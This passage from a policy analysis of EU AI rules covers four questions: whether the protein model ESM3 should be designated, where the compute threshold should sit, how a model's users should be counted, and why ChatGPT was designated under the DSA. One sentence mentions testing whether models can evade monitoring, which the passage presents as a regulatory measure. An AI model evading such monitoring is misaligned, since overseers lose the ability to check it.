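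Their argument starts from the seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing an agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. Anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII suggests that legislators had models like ESM3 in mind.

The obstacle is that only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. The July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 produces proteins instead, and the guidelines list models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues replied that the guidelines are not binding, that the Act never defines "significant generality", and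 that ESM3 can do many different tasks within biology. They wanted the Commission to designate ESM3 on this broader reading and then revise the guidelines.

One of their facts appears to be wrong. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and 771 billion tokens as its training data. The usual formula gives a far lower total:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

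Repeated passes over the data would raise this, but hardly 160-fold. The published figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's own filtered service. If so, the version that anyone can download would fall below even the 10^23 in the guidelines.

The case for designation is even weaker on the evidence of danger. The researchers acknowledge that they rated the seven steps using their own judgement of ESM3's documentation, and they ran no experiments. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who in 2025 thought biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Designation under Article 51 also depends on whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Being the best at protein design is different, and a court might well reject the comparison.

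Their argument is more persuasive about the structure of the law. If a specialised biology model did become dangerous, lowering the threshold would not bring it into the tier, because it would still not meet the definition of "general-purpose". Qureshi and colleagues suggest an amendment that would let the Commission designate such a model directly, which would be a cleaner solution than stretching the word "general".

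### Whether to move the threshold

The main argument for a higher compute threshold is that it would reduce workload. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have sharply reduced the number of models in the tier in 2025. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. It calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. A higher threshold would also spare companies whose models are large but unremarkable.

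A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs has a precedent in the United States in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of advanced AI. Anthropic supported that law and described its figure as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on statements by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that 10^26 on its own could miss capable models. He also expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believed Anthropic's training was more efficient. A company asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models is more credible than one asking for an exemption, though Anthropic may also see an advantage in rules it is well prepared to meet.

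McCandlish's point is a strong reply to the call for 10^26, but it does not address the worry about workload. A higher threshold excludes more of the models that lag behind but also misses more of the efficient ones, and a lower threshold does the reverse. Updating the threshold every year would not remove this trade-off, because developers differ in efficiency at any given time. Anthropic's own proposal for managing the pace of AI development, as Radar Digital describes it, combines several measures, including tests of what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring. The Commission could move partway in that direction, because Article 51 lets it add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the threshold.

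The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, and there was no sign of a change by early December. Any amendment would take time, because the Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three.

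## Counting the users of AI and designating ChatGPT (2025–2026)

The AI Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether to put it in the stricter tier, but does not explain how to count the model's users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a method. It presented reach as one criterion to use alongside others, such as capabilities and compute.

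They were concerned about harms that arise only when many people use the same model. A slight slant in a chatbot's answers could shift public opinion if it reaches millions of people, though it hardly matters in a single answer. Their examples were a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that puts gender stereotypes into stories, one biased towards American customs and one that misleads people about climate change.

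A model need not be among the most advanced to do any of this. The researchers accepted that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so they expected these harms to be less severe than, say, a model's help with a biological weapon. But they thought the harms were almost certainly already happening through ordinary use. They did not measure how far biased answers change people's minds, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

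### Who counts as a model's user

Röttger and colleagues define a user as someone who sends something to a model and gets a response. People who only read an AI-written article, or scroll through a feed that a model has sorted, do not count. This is narrower than the DSA's test, which counts anyone who sees a platform's content. Röttger and colleagues left out this kind of exposure because it would make practically every internet user a user of the major models, and the number would then be useless to a regulator. The drawback is that the count may rise by only one when a model writes a false story that a million people read.

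Each month, companies that give people access to a model would report three figures for it:

- registered users of an app or website who sent the model more than a set number of requests
- IP addresses, which identify internet connections, that sent more than that number without an account
- customers who sent more than that number through an API

The set number should be high enough to exclude people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The enforcing authority would add up the figures for each model. The researchers rejected surveys because few people know which version of a model they are using. They also rejected public signs of popularity, such as downloads, because these do not show how many people use a model in a given month.

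API figures alone could be far too low, because one customer may be a company whose own app has millions of users. That company would therefore report its users as well. The following figures, for one month in the EU, are invented:

| Route to the model | Reported users |
|---|---|
| Developer's app, registered users | 6,000,000 |
| Developer's app, IP addresses without an account | 1,000,000 |
| Developer's API | 20,000 |
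| Travel company's chatbot, which uses the API | 3,000,000 |
| Total | 10,020,000 |

If 500,000 people use both the app and the travel chatbot, the total counts them twice, and the model has about 9.5 million users. The total also includes the travel company itself as one user, because it is an API customer. But without the company's report, the total would have been only 7.02 million. If the model's slant changed the mind of one user in a thousand on some issue, it would affect about 9,500 people.

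Röttger and colleagues accepted double counting because they expected its effect to be negligible. This is reasonable if most people use a model through a single app, but less so if they also use it through their search engine, office software and phone.

They named no final threshold, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people in the EU use each model. They expected a few models to have many millions of users and most to have few. They proposed starting the reporting several months before setting a threshold, and mentioned "millions of users" as a rough guide to when reach might matter.

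Such a count would also restart with each new model. A developer could move 50 million people to a new version overnight, and the regulator would learn of it only from the next monthly report.

The study acknowledged several drawbacks. A test based only on reach would bring in weaker models that happen to be popular, so more companies would have to comply, and it could dilute the law's focus on dangers from the most advanced models. Regulators would need experts on social effects as well as on security, and bias is politically contentious. The duties also fit imperfectly, since evaluations and risk reports can cover bias but protecting a model from theft does nothing about it. The study did not settle whether the benefits outweighed these drawbacks, or whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand monthly user reports.

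### ChatGPT passes 45 million

OpenAI was already counting some of its EU users for the DSA. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can search the web, and that both the company and the Commission had treated it as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024. Search Engine Land reported a rise from 11.2 million average monthly users to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, both below the threshold. Travel Tomorrow and Search Engine Journal give the next two figures, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

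| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI published the figure of 120.4 million users in October 2025. The Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT, though it had designated Shein two months after a comparable report. The difficulty was how the DSA applied to ChatGPT, not how many users it had. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* recalls that in October the Commission had indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were part of a service it had already designated. ChatGPT was a separate service. In April 2026 a spokesman still said that the Commission had to analyse language models "case-by-case", according to Reuters' *EU weighing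 tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. The companies have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's deadline falls more than 14 months after it reported an audience of over two and a half times the threshold.

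No court challenge had appeared by early December. The deadline had probably passed, since a company has two months and ten days after notification to bring one. However, the General Court publishes new cases with some delay, so a challenge may have been filed but not yet published.

### Whether a service that writes answers is a search engine

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and that returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that ChatGPT fits this definition because it reads relevant websites on the user's behalf and writes up what it finds, and the definition does not require a list of links. Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, said in Inside Telecom's *Europe’s Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT* that the drafters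 had not foreseen ChatGPT but that it fits their wording.

Classifying ChatGPT as an "intermediary" is harder. The DSA divides intermediaries into services that transmit other people's information, store it temporarily to speed up transmission, or host it. Joan Barata, a legal scholar, told Tech Policy Press (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*) that ChatGPT did not seem to belong to any of these categories. Lorente and Gardhouse replied in *Between search and platform* (2026) that search engines are hosting services, and that ChatGPT is too because it stores what users type and the custom versions of it that they make.

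This is the weaker part of the case for designation. Many services store what their customers type without becoming intermediaries, and ChatGPT's answers are new text that no third party has uploaded. But Google Search and Bing do not fit neatly into the three categories either, and both have been in the top tier since 2023. ChatGPT does much the same job when it searches the web. No court had ruled on the question by February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog.

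The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission described it as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web, and held that this makes it a search engine under the DSA. The term "hybrid service" describes a product with several functions, at least one of which the law covers, and does not create a new legal category.

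The Commission could have tried to classify ChatGPT as a platform instead of a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, pointed out that this might have helped OpenAI, because platforms have some protection from liability for what their users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that its answers are somebody else's content. The search-engine label avoids most of this problem but perhaps not all of it, since the DSA also treats search engines as intermediaries.

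### What ChatGPT's count leaves out

OpenAI confirmed in a statement reported by PYMNTS that its figures include only people who use ChatGPT to search. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter or talks to it about loneliness is not counted unless it also searches the web for them. The total number of ChatGPT users in the EU must therefore be higher than 185.6 million. The Commission has not endorsed OpenAI's counting method. According to PPC Land, the Commission's list of designated services includes a note that the companies supplied the figures themselves.

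ChatGPT has so many users that the omission made no difference to whether it crossed the threshold. The omission matters more for what OpenAI must now assess. In Stan's example of a local election, the DSA should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT for the candidates' names, but it may not apply when the person goes on to discuss whom to vote for, even though either answer could contain misinformation.

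Vermeulen and Lemoine thought the designation could extend further. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. Other designations support a narrower reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its private messages, and in January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a broadcasting feature with 51.7 million users. But private messages come from other people, whereas ChatGPT's searches and conversations share one interface and can mix in a single conversation, so it is hard to assess one without the other. The Commission had not settled by December whether the designation covers the chat function.

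The gap is wider for chatbots that do not search. If 100 million Europeans used a companion chatbot that neither looked anything up nor published what they wrote, its user count under the DSA would be zero, because it would have no search users and no platform users. Yet such a chatbot could do more harm than a search engine to minors and to mental well-being, and the DSA lists both harms among its systemic risks.

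### Two laws for one product

The DSA applies to ChatGPT as a service, and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to the models behind it. OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API, but ChatGPT's user count does not include people who use the models in other companies' products.

Recital 118 of the AI Act deals with the overlap by keeping the presumption from the November 2023 draft. A provider that manages a designated service's risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the "corresponding obligations" in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) warned that this can work only if companies assess the service and the model together. A model's error matters more when a search engine shows it to millions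 of people, and adding a model to a search engine changes what people find.

Slanted ChatGPT answers about an election would probably belong in the DSA assessment. The duty to protect a model from theft has no counterpart in the DSA, so OpenAI could hardly claim to have met it by assessing ChatGPT under that law. A recital only guides how courts and regulators read the binding articles, so less clear cases, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, remain open to dispute.

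In July 2026 legislators amended the AI Act and clarified who supervises AI in designated services. Recital 32 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the Commission supervises an AI system under the AI Act if the system is a designated platform or search engine, or part of one. ChatGPT is itself a designated service, as the Commission designated it five weeks after the amendments took effect.

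The DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit are the "first point of entry" for examining such a system. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate and penalise breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which could hamper this cooperation. If DSA staff found evidence of a breach of the AI Act in OpenAI's risk assessment, the AI Office might have to obtain that evidence again under its own powers.

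### Spread among users and through products

Hacker and colleagues argued that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models and to an impact on the EU market. A model can therefore drop out of the AI Act's definition when better ones appear, even if it has as many users and does as much harm as before.

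They tested this on "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. These tend to become rarer as models improve, so they are hard to call specific to the most advanced models, but they can mislead people on a large scale. The DSA covers them when, for example, a designated search engine gives voters false information about an election. They also cited image models well behind the frontier that people use to create fake nude pictures of others.

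The two laws also address different ways that harm spreads. The DSA's threshold concerns what Hacker and colleagues call "horizontal" spread, among the users of one service, while the AI Act concerns "vertical" spread, from a model into the products that other companies build on it. A biased model inside recruitment and lending software could affect millions of people even if none of those products came near 45 million users. The count that Röttger and colleagues proposed would also miss most of these people, because a rejected job applicant, for example, has not used the model.

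Hacker and colleagues' criticism of the AI Act's definition is persuasive, but it does not show that a user count is the better trigger. The DSA lists a broad range of harms, but only services that already have a very large audience must assess them. Hacker and colleagues themselves accept that legislators may use compute or another threshold to limit who has to comply, provided the law does not imply that only models above the threshold can cause systemic risk.

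A powerful model can have few users if its developer restricts access. In November 2026, Anthropic announced two versions of one underlying model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. A count of Mythos users would be low because Anthropic restricts the version that could do more damage if misused. Adding Fable users could make the count large, but only because Anthropic also chose to release a public version.

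If an approved user misused Mythos, or someone stole it, a single attack could do serious harm even if the model never spread among users or into other products. The AI Act could still put Mythos in the stricter tier, either because training the underlying model took more than 10^25 FLOP or because of its capabilities.
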